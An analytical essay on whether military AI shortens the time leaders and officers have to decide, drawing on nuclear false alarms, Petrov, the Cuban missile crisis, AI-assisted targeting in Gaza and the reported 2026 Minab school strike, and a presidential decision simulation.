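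People who knew the Soviet programme disagree about how much of this existed. In interviews in the early 1990s, General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that would launch the missiles automatically if every command centre was gone. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who worked at a missile research institute, said engineers designed one but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev turned it down. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but someone had to activate it by hand. More recent accounts mostly agree with Yarynich that officers in the bunker made the final decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still operating.

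These disagreements affect how reassuring Perimeter is. If officers in the bunker decide, it is a form of predelegation that takes effect only after an attack. If it is fully automatic, a sensor fault and a communications failure together could launch the missiles while the leader is waiting for better information. No public record shows a leader using it to wait out an alarm. Perimeter gained time by guaranteeing retaliation rather than by analysing the warning better, and submarines at sea can provide much of the same guarantee while leaving the decision to people.

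### Better information in a crisis

AI could help most by recognising a false alarm before it reaches a president. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

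Better information might also reduce tension during the slower part of a crisis. Leaders who can see that an opponent's mobile launchers are still in their garrisons have less reason to raise their own alert level. But Agahi, like the SIPRI researchers, doubts that AI can judge intentions as well as it detects launches.

The way software presents a finding can also affect how hurried a decision maker feels. The Federation of American Scientists' report describes two hypothetical screens, one with a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and another with a flashing red box that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same missile, but a president who saw the red box would probably feel more hurried.

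Good information won't calm officers who don't believe it. Horowitz expects people to trust military AI too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, even as it improves. He expects their trust to match its performance only once they have more experience with it. While trust is too low, officers might disregard software that correctly identifies a false alarm. He adds that a little distrust could be useful in missile warning because it guards against automation bias.

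### The time it takes to check an alarm

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make the main argument against the hope that AI will give decision makers more time. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, they argue that people must check an AI warning before acting on it, and that checking may take as much time as the AI saved, or more.

They give three reasons. A good test result measures a system's average performance, so an officer can't tell from it whether the alarm on the screen is one of the system's rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems can also make errors that a person would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by feeding them deliberately misleading inputs. And officers may need to know why the system raised the alarm, which is hard to find out because much of its processing is opaque.

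In the formula, detection time (s) falls and checking time (v) rises, so D grows only if AI saves more time on detection than it adds to checking. Suppose AI cuts detection from two minutes to one but lengthens checking from five minutes to eight. D then falls from 18 minutes to 16 with a 30-minute window, and from 3 minutes to 1 with a 15-minute window.

Amoroso and colleagues reason from known weaknesses of machine learning and do not report a trial that timed the checks. Whether v rises probably depends on how a state installs the software. If the existing satellite processing and radar stay in place, officers can check an AI alarm much as they check alarms now. If the AI replaces the old processing, they need a new way to check its alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' report suggests that they would not have time for an independent check. In that case v might not rise, but only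 because the officers had skipped the check, and the president would spend the extra minutes deliberating about an unverified alarm.

A short calculation shows why skipping it would be reckless. Imagine a system that examines 100,000 suspicious events, only one of which is a real attack. It detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. It will produce about 100 false alarms and probably one true one. By Bayes' rule, which combines the chance of an attack before the alarm with the reliability of the alarm:

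P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

So there is only about a 1 per cent chance that an alarm is real, even though the system sounds very accurate. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its previous value, the chance rises only to about 50 per cent. A second sensor with the original error rates does more, provided its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's:

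| Chance of an attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find because there is no large set of nuclear attacks on which to train or test a warning system. Engineers would have to rely on simulated data. The starting probability is even harder to estimate. An attack is more likely in a crisis than in peacetime, but nobody can say whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 1,000. After a single alarm, the first figure gives a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real, and the second gives about 50 per cent. Scharre, who argued against Mineiro in the CSIS debate, pointed to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a satellite warning in 1983. Petrov thought that a surprise attack would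 involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, a judgement about American strategy that he could not have got from the satellite data.

The table also depends on the satellite and radar making independent errors. Vaddi hopes that AI will combine intelligence from many sources faster than people can, and Agahi describes Pentagon plans for such software. But if one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the second would add little evidence. A state would need a separate way of analysing the radar data to keep the check useful.

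## The case that the time pressure comes from one's own side

Officers can have too little time to check a target even when their opponent is slow, because their own superiors want more decisions from them. According to this view, an armed force that installs software that can propose hundreds of targets a day will expect its staff to approve hundreds a day, whoever the enemy is.

### Induced time scarcity

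Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear warning as an example of inherent time scarcity and Israel's war in Gaza as an example of induced scarcity. If press reports are right, Israeli commanders created the shortage by pressing their subordinates to keep pace with the software.

If n officers each work h hours a day and must review N targets, they can spend r = nh/N hours on each. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts can give eight hours to each of ten targets. If software lengthens the list to 1,000 and nobody hires more officers, each target gets less than five minutes, even if the opponent has done nothing. The commander could undo the change by asking for ten targets again, but some targets would move in the meantime, so the opponent always matters to some degree.

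Campaigners and lawyers first demanded meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues would extend that demand to decision-support software, even though a person always approves the strike. Under their "extended meaningful human control", the person must be able to tell whether the software has interpreted the evidence correctly, weigh its advice, foresee the likely effects of following it, and reject it. That person should catch the software's failures, answer for the result and make the moral choice. A hurried officer is still formally responsible for the result, but they argue that in practice the officer risks more by overruling the software than by approving its advice, because a bad override is a personal mistake, whereas the officer can blame the software for a bad approval.

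Lack of time is therefore only part of the problem. Let p be the chance that a proposed target is wrong, A the penalty an officer expects for approving a wrong one, and k what the officer loses by checking properly, such as falling behind colleagues. If a check always finds the error, the officer gains from checking only when pA > k. If p is 10 per cent, A must be more than ten times k. A commander who counts approvals raises k, and one who lets staff blame the software lowers A. Officers in that position might skip the check even when they have time for it.

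### Targeting in Gaza

The evidence from Gaza comes mostly from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, in 2023, was about Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that proposes targets to bomb. Output reportedly rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues credit these figures to unnamed sources in the Israeli targeting division. But Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had given the same numbers in a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet about the 2021 war in Gaza, so the rise in output is better supported than the rest of the story.

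The rest of the case relies on anonymous sources. One told Abraham that the work was like a factory, that staff had no time to look into a target deeply, and that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

The second investigation, in April 2024, described Lavender, which marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. One officer reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them. If so, the checks were short partly because the army required so little checking.

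Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples, such as a person who shared a Hamas member's name or had inherited that member's phone number. Checking that the target was male would miss most such errors.

The figures of 100 targets a day and 20 seconds per check come from different systems, so they should not be combined. Even if both applied to the same system, one officer could do 100 checks of 20 seconds in 33 minutes, so that volume alone cannot explain such short checks. Lavender's longer lists might explain them, since 20 officers working eight-hour shifts and spending an hour on each name would need about six months to check 30,000 people.

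The claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers, who all had first-hand involvement according to the +972 text that Progressive Hub reposted. The Guardian published a similar report, but The Conversation points out that it used the same sources, so it does not confirm the story independently. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of a personal habit, and no outsider has published logs that would show how typical it was. But the officers were describing conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which makes fabrication less likely.

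The Israeli military replied that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's columnist. This reply is compatible with the testimony, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has still made the decision. In a statement to the Guardian, the military also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That statement conflicts with what the officers described, and probably only internal records could settle the disagreement.

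Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice breaks the legal duty to take precautions in attack, but this conclusion depends on the testimony being accurate.

A 2021 book also offers a clue to motive. Its author, "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to the extract from Abraham's article in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024). So at least one senior officer regarded human approval as an obstacle to output two years before the war.

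### The institutional argument

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that institutions determine what military automation does. Commercial AI works well where firms have plentiful data, stable rules and agreed goals. These conditions are much rarer in war, so the results depend on how well an armed force has organised its information and judgement. The same software could therefore give officers more time in one headquarters and less in another.

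The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes a related argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compares the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. She treats AI as a new element in an old kind of failure. If she is right, slowing the software down would not be enough, because the Pentagon had made similar mistakes before.

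### The 2026 war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Anthropic's Claude model, which ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

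The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that May that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) also says that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley does not define either measure, and he was making the case for the programme to Congress. His figures show that the Pentagon values speed, but not how long anyone looked at a target before approving it.

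#### What investigators found at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

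As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so what is known about the causes comes from people who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. They agree most closely about the data. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base. Two further sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike.

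The role of AI is less certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in its recommendations. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision.

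*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays more of Bloomberg's account, though it comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline overstates the case. Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, though it later added a feature that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

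A rough calculation shows how much such a cut can reduce review time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person working without sleep could have spent less than a minute and a half on each target, and ten people could have spent about 14 minutes. Many targets would not have needed that team's attention, and much of the work could have been done earlier. Even so, the Pentagon, not Iran, chose to have fewer reviewers.

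#### Whether haste caused the strike

There are good reasons to doubt that lack of time was the main cause. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said the compound was a fixed target that would probably have been on a list built over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. They said reviewers would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. These leaders were outsiders describing normal procedure and did not witness what happened. But an official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so officers who consulted only the main database could have taken a week and still approved the strike.

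The best evidence for haste comes from three other CNN sources. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained alerts. This seems to conflict with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the alerts appeared in a different system or flagged only the age of the data.

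If the CNN sources are right, bad records caused the error and haste removed a chance to catch it. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch, so someone with a few minutes and a recent picture would probably have recognized the site as a school.

#### What Congress heard

Oliverio reports that the critics at the September 2026 hearing in Washington also warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. This was very likely the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. It lists no one from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how officers approved particular strikes.

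NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the leaders of the House defence committees knew little about the use of AI in Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop. He may be right, but that would not show how long the person had to decide.

None of this reporting shows how AI-assisted targeting affected deliberation on the side being struck, including how long Iranian leaders or Hamas commanders had to decide and whether they skipped consultations they would otherwise have held. Stanley mentions that Iran fired drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Iran could therefore still retaliate, but its leaders might have debated those attacks or left commanders to follow standing orders. Records of when leaders met, when they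 sent orders and which commanders acted alone would be much more informative.

### Would commanders hurry without a fast rival?

Neither Hamas nor Iran was known for targeting faster than its opponent, which suggests that armed forces will adopt machine-speed targeting even without a faster enemy. A shortage of analysts also gives them a reason to want the software. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Stanley traces Maven to a similar problem in 2017, when analysts spent 16-hour days watching drone video. An armed force with more footage than its analysts can watch would want help even if no other country had AI.

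Rivalry also matters. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the advantages of AI. Amoroso and colleagues themselves think that fear of falling behind already influences the doctrine of leading military powers, so the scarcity they call induced may come partly from a rival. However, officials have a reason to stress foreign competition whatever their real motive, because it helps them win budgets.

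The two motives probably matter at different stages. Fear of China helps explain why the Pentagon paid for fast targeting software. It explains much less well why US forces had to hit 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, or why a strike on a fixed site could not wait for a new photograph. The wish for surprise explains the first day better, since an attacker wants to hit as much as possible before the enemy disperses. That pressure comes from the enemy, but it would exist even if the enemy had no AI.

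Better evidence would compare how the same organisation behaves in different conditions:

| Evidence | If a fast rival imposes the pressure | If the organisation imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time against fast and slow opponents | Shorter against fast opponents | Much the same against both |
| Review time for fixed and moving targets | Short mainly for moving targets | Short for both |
| Hours saved by software when the enemy is slow | Staff spend them on checking | Commanders ask for more targets |
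| Date when the pace rose | After the rival became faster | After the organisation's own software arrived |

The evidence from Gaza and Iran suggests that the time pressure came more from the attacker's own organisation than from the enemy. The Minab compound could not move, and the Israeli army produced more targets once it had its own software. But in both wars a much stronger force attacked a weaker one, so neither shows how the same staffs would behave against a fast opponent.

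The records needed for these comparisons may not exist. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Developers' tests can't replace those records. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that such tests reveal little about how people use AI under stress in a military hierarchy. An experiment could provide better evidence by randomly assigning targeting teams a fast or slow opponent, and a quota or no quota. If quotas shortened review times even against a slow opponent, that would be strong evidence of self-imposed pressure.

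The experience of targeting staff applies only imperfectly to a nuclear crisis, because no superior counts a president's approvals, though the officers who brief the president do have superiors. General Butler's complaint about the launch planners describes a shortage of time that his own side created, and modern AI had nothing to do with it. Some of the time pressure that Amoroso and colleagues attribute to missile flight times also comes from one's own side, at least for a government whose submarines would survive an attack.

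## Do leaders decide worse with less time? Crises and experiments

Time pressure can come from an opponent's AI, from missile flight times or from the habits of a leader's own side, but it is dangerous only if it makes leaders decide worse. It does not always do so. Some officers have judged an alarm correctly within minutes, and some leaders have used extra time to prepare a war they wanted.

### July 1914 and October 1962

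The best-known comparison, in the political scientist Ole Holsti's *Time, Alternatives, and Communications* (1972), is between the weeks before the First World War and the Cuban missile crisis. For 1914, Holsti and his colleagues at Stanford coded thousands of statements in the diplomatic papers of the European powers. As war approached, leaders mentioned time pressure more often and distant consequences less. They increasingly described their own actions as forced on them, while believing that their enemies could still choose. Messages also multiplied until officials struggled to keep up.

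A leader who thinks only the enemy has a choice will probably send an ultimatum, as several did in 1914. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer on 23 July, and on 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Military plans added to the pressure. The tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that night after a telegram from the Kaiser, and reinstated it the next day because his generals insisted a partial mobilisation would wreck their plans. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send his army only against Russia, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

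But the July crisis lasted 37 days, from the assassination in Sarajevo to Britain's entry into the war, almost three times as long as the missile crisis. The government in Vienna took 25 of those days to prepare its ultimatum. It wrote demands that it expected Serbia to reject and held them back until the French president had left a meeting with the tsar in St Petersburg. The governments that had to respond were short of time, and most of that pressure was induced by ultimatums and mobilisation timetables. If the historian Fritz Fischer was right that German leaders wanted the war, another week might have changed little.

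In October 1962 the American government had almost a week to think in secret. A spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October, President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th, and he announced the discovery on the 22nd. His tape recordings show that on the first day he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Kennedy talked as though he had already decided to destroy the missiles.

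Objections emerged over the next few days. George Ball of the State Department and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept adding targets, until a quick strike had become hundreds of sorties. By 20 October the President had chosen a naval blockade. The next day the general whose aircraft would have carried out the strike told him that it would probably miss about a tenth of the known missiles. The strongest objection never came up because nobody in the room knew that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops on the island, several times the American estimate, and that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons.

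In December 1962, President Kennedy said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours of the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably have chosen less prudently. Robert Kennedy wrote much the same in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*. Both men had reason to make their deliberations look wise, but the tapes confirm their account of where the discussion began. The Joint Chiefs had the same extra time and heard many of the same objections, but still wanted an air strike. The extra time may have helped mainly because the President already had doubts and needed a few days to find an alternative.

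The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock found a related contrast in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977). They scored leaders' messages for how many perspectives the writer recognised and how well the writer connected them. In 1914 the messages became simpler towards the climax, and in 1962 they became more complex. But the decision to go to war could have caused the simpler thinking, rather than the reverse, since a leader who has decided on war has less reason to consider the other side's view.

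Comparing the crises of 1914 and 1962 cannot isolate the effect of time, because they differed in other ways. In 1962 both sides had nuclear weapons, and Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how governments went to war in 1914.

A longer crisis also leaves more time for accidents. On 27 October 1962, the twelfth day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. At sea, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to one officer aboard, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior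 officer, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

If the chance of such an incident leading to war is h per day, the chance over T days is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If h is 1 per cent, an invented figure, the risk over 13 days is about 12 per cent. But the actual risk varied from day to day. Kennedy's advisers held their most useful debate before the blockade began, when few forces were in contact. All three incidents came after the two sides had raised their alert levels and sent ships and aircraft close to each other. The secret week also had a drawback, because Soviet crews used it to get some of the missiles ready to fire.

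### The American false alarms

Missile warning is a harsher test, because people have only minutes to decide. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how officers sorted signals at the time. The system centred on NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. A doubtful signal led to a conference of duty officers. If the signal still looked threatening, they called a threat assessment conference with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Only a missile attack conference included the President, and nobody had ever convened one.

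Officers had a lot of practice dismissing signals. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. From January 1979 to mid-1980, only four alarms reached the level of a threat assessment.

One of the four left an unusually direct record of what it is like to have almost no time. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel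 Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

#### The training data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. In a real attack, the first land-based missiles would have arrived in about half an hour, and any fired from submarines sooner. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Engineers could never reproduce the fault exactly.

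Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the President or the defence secretary aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches. According to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive, staff could not immediately recognise the data as false, but the threat conference found many anomalies and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

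The timing is uncertain. According to a later National Security Archive headline, screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That conflicts with the official account, whose writers had an interest in making the response look quick and competent. But if NORAD had reached that conclusion, officers should have called a missile attack conference, and Hart and Goldwater found that they never did.

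#### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Soon the Pentagon's screen showed a different attack.

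Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

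The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat conference, according to a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

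Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They defended the order to start the engines as prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape and the crews could not attack without further orders. On this view, a reversible action gains time for checking. But an official from GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Reporters at the time asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert and raised their own in response. A US defence official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

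The Air Force did slow down its procedure for alerting bombers. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert them at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

#### Brzezinski's minutes

In one of these alarms, a false warning nearly reached the President. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for a second call, which raised the number to 2,200. By then he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

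The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019), an arms control advocate, places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which suits a call at three, and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced 2,200. (It could not have produced 250, but Gates was retelling a story he had heard from Brzezinski.)

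If the story is roughly right, it is the best historical evidence that short deadlines are dangerous. An experienced adviser, alone at night, had decided to recommend nuclear retaliation because of a display error, and he changed his mind only because a check came back in time. With two minutes less, Carter would have heard a recommendation to retaliate from a man he trusted, though he might still have refused or insisted on waiting.

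### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a politically worse moment. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet sensors could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but a Pershing might arrive in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

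Shortly after midnight, the satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The operators who watched the satellites' pictures could not see a launch, and ground radar could not yet have detected a missile so far away. Petrov reported a false alarm within minutes. He thought five missiles were too few for a surprise attack, and he knew that the system was new and did not trust it. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

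Petrov told interviewers years later that he had thought the odds about even. Much of the story depends on those interviews. He could not have launched anything himself, and if he had reported an attack, officers above him might also have doubted it. Even so, his case counts against any simple rule that less time means worse judgement. Slovic and Lin (2020) warn that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons, but Petrov's reaction was fast, partly intuitive and right.

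On 25 January 1995 a warning apparently did reach a leader. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it could be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system. He reportedly conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff while operators tracked the rocket. Within several minutes the operators could see that it was heading away from Russia.

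Specialists disagree about how serious this was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and some Russian officers and outside analysts suspect he exaggerated the incident for political reasons. Relations with the United States were also fairly good, and a single rocket did not look like the start of a war. If Yeltsin did deliberate, he had only minutes and did not launch, but the conditions were about as easy as they could be for such an alarm.

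### Why the good record proves little

None of these alarms led to a launch, but six cases are too few to show that people handle them safely. The six are the four American threat conferences, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. If each had the same chance f of ending in a mistaken launch, the largest f that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of six safe outcomes satisfies (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 0.39. The record is therefore compatible with a risk anywhere from almost zero to about 39 per cent per alarm. Selection makes the record even less informative, because if one of the alarms had started a nuclear war, no historians might have survived to record it.

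The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that small changes in circumstances could have made the American alarms more dangerous, such as a Soviet missile test at the same moment or a political crisis that put officers on edge. Petrov's case is only one example, but it shows that tension does not always lead people to believe an alarm.

The alarms also tested whether officers could establish that missiles were coming, a narrower task than a leader's judgement. This was a factual question that they could check with independent sensors. In the terms of the earlier formula, officers spent most of these minutes on v, the time for verification, and the American alarms never reached a president who had to use D. A real Soviet launch produced a similar result in March 1980, when training missiles fired in the Pacific seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada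 and part of Oregon. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles' landing point was clear.

Verification therefore seems to require a minimum amount of time. Officers usually needed about five to eight minutes to dismiss the alarms. Losing two minutes would probably not affect people who have twenty, but it could leave people who have seven without time for the check they need to reach the right answer. A president has to decide how to respond, which is a different question that can't be settled with radar data.

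### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, used virtual reality to put people in the President's position. They named their simulation the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that holds the President's launch codes. They ran it from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which does not give the number of participants. The research consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

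In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes taking part in a simulation that begins in the Oval Office. A siren sounded, and a military aide led him to an underground situation room. Voices told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles from Russia, probably aimed at the American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. With 12 minutes and 44 seconds on the clock, a general warned him that he would lose all the silo missiles if he did not decide before it reached zero.

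The aide then put three options in front of him:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | A wider range of nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
| Broadest strike | The above, plus war industries and the Russian leadership | 30 to 45 million |

Borger's account suggests how the time is lost. The siren kept him from following the briefing, and he took several minutes to remember that a president could order someone to turn it off. He asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, and nobody could rule it out. He eventually rejected all three options and ordered a strike only if missiles landed and the attack proved real. He then froze, and didn't think of calling Vladimir Putin until afterwards.

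Kütt told Borger that the great majority of early participants had chosen one of the three strikes rather than wait, and that "very few" had declined to respond. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who chose a strike at two-thirds. According to the interview, people launched even when they had been warned that the alarm might be false. The two accounts may differ because Kütt was talking about only some of the sessions. Weiner thought that some participants chose an option simply because they wanted the experience to end.

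Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security presents the results as a reason to doubt that a president would decide rationally during an attack. The results support that doubt, but it is hard to say how far time pressure was responsible. The descriptions of the study mention no group that had an hour instead of 15 minutes. Participants also faced noise, missing advisers and a general who pressed them to act, and any of these could have led them to launch. The scenario also has no correct answer, so the launch rate measures how people respond, not how often they are wrong. Someone who believes in prompt retaliation might think the third who held back made the wrong choice.

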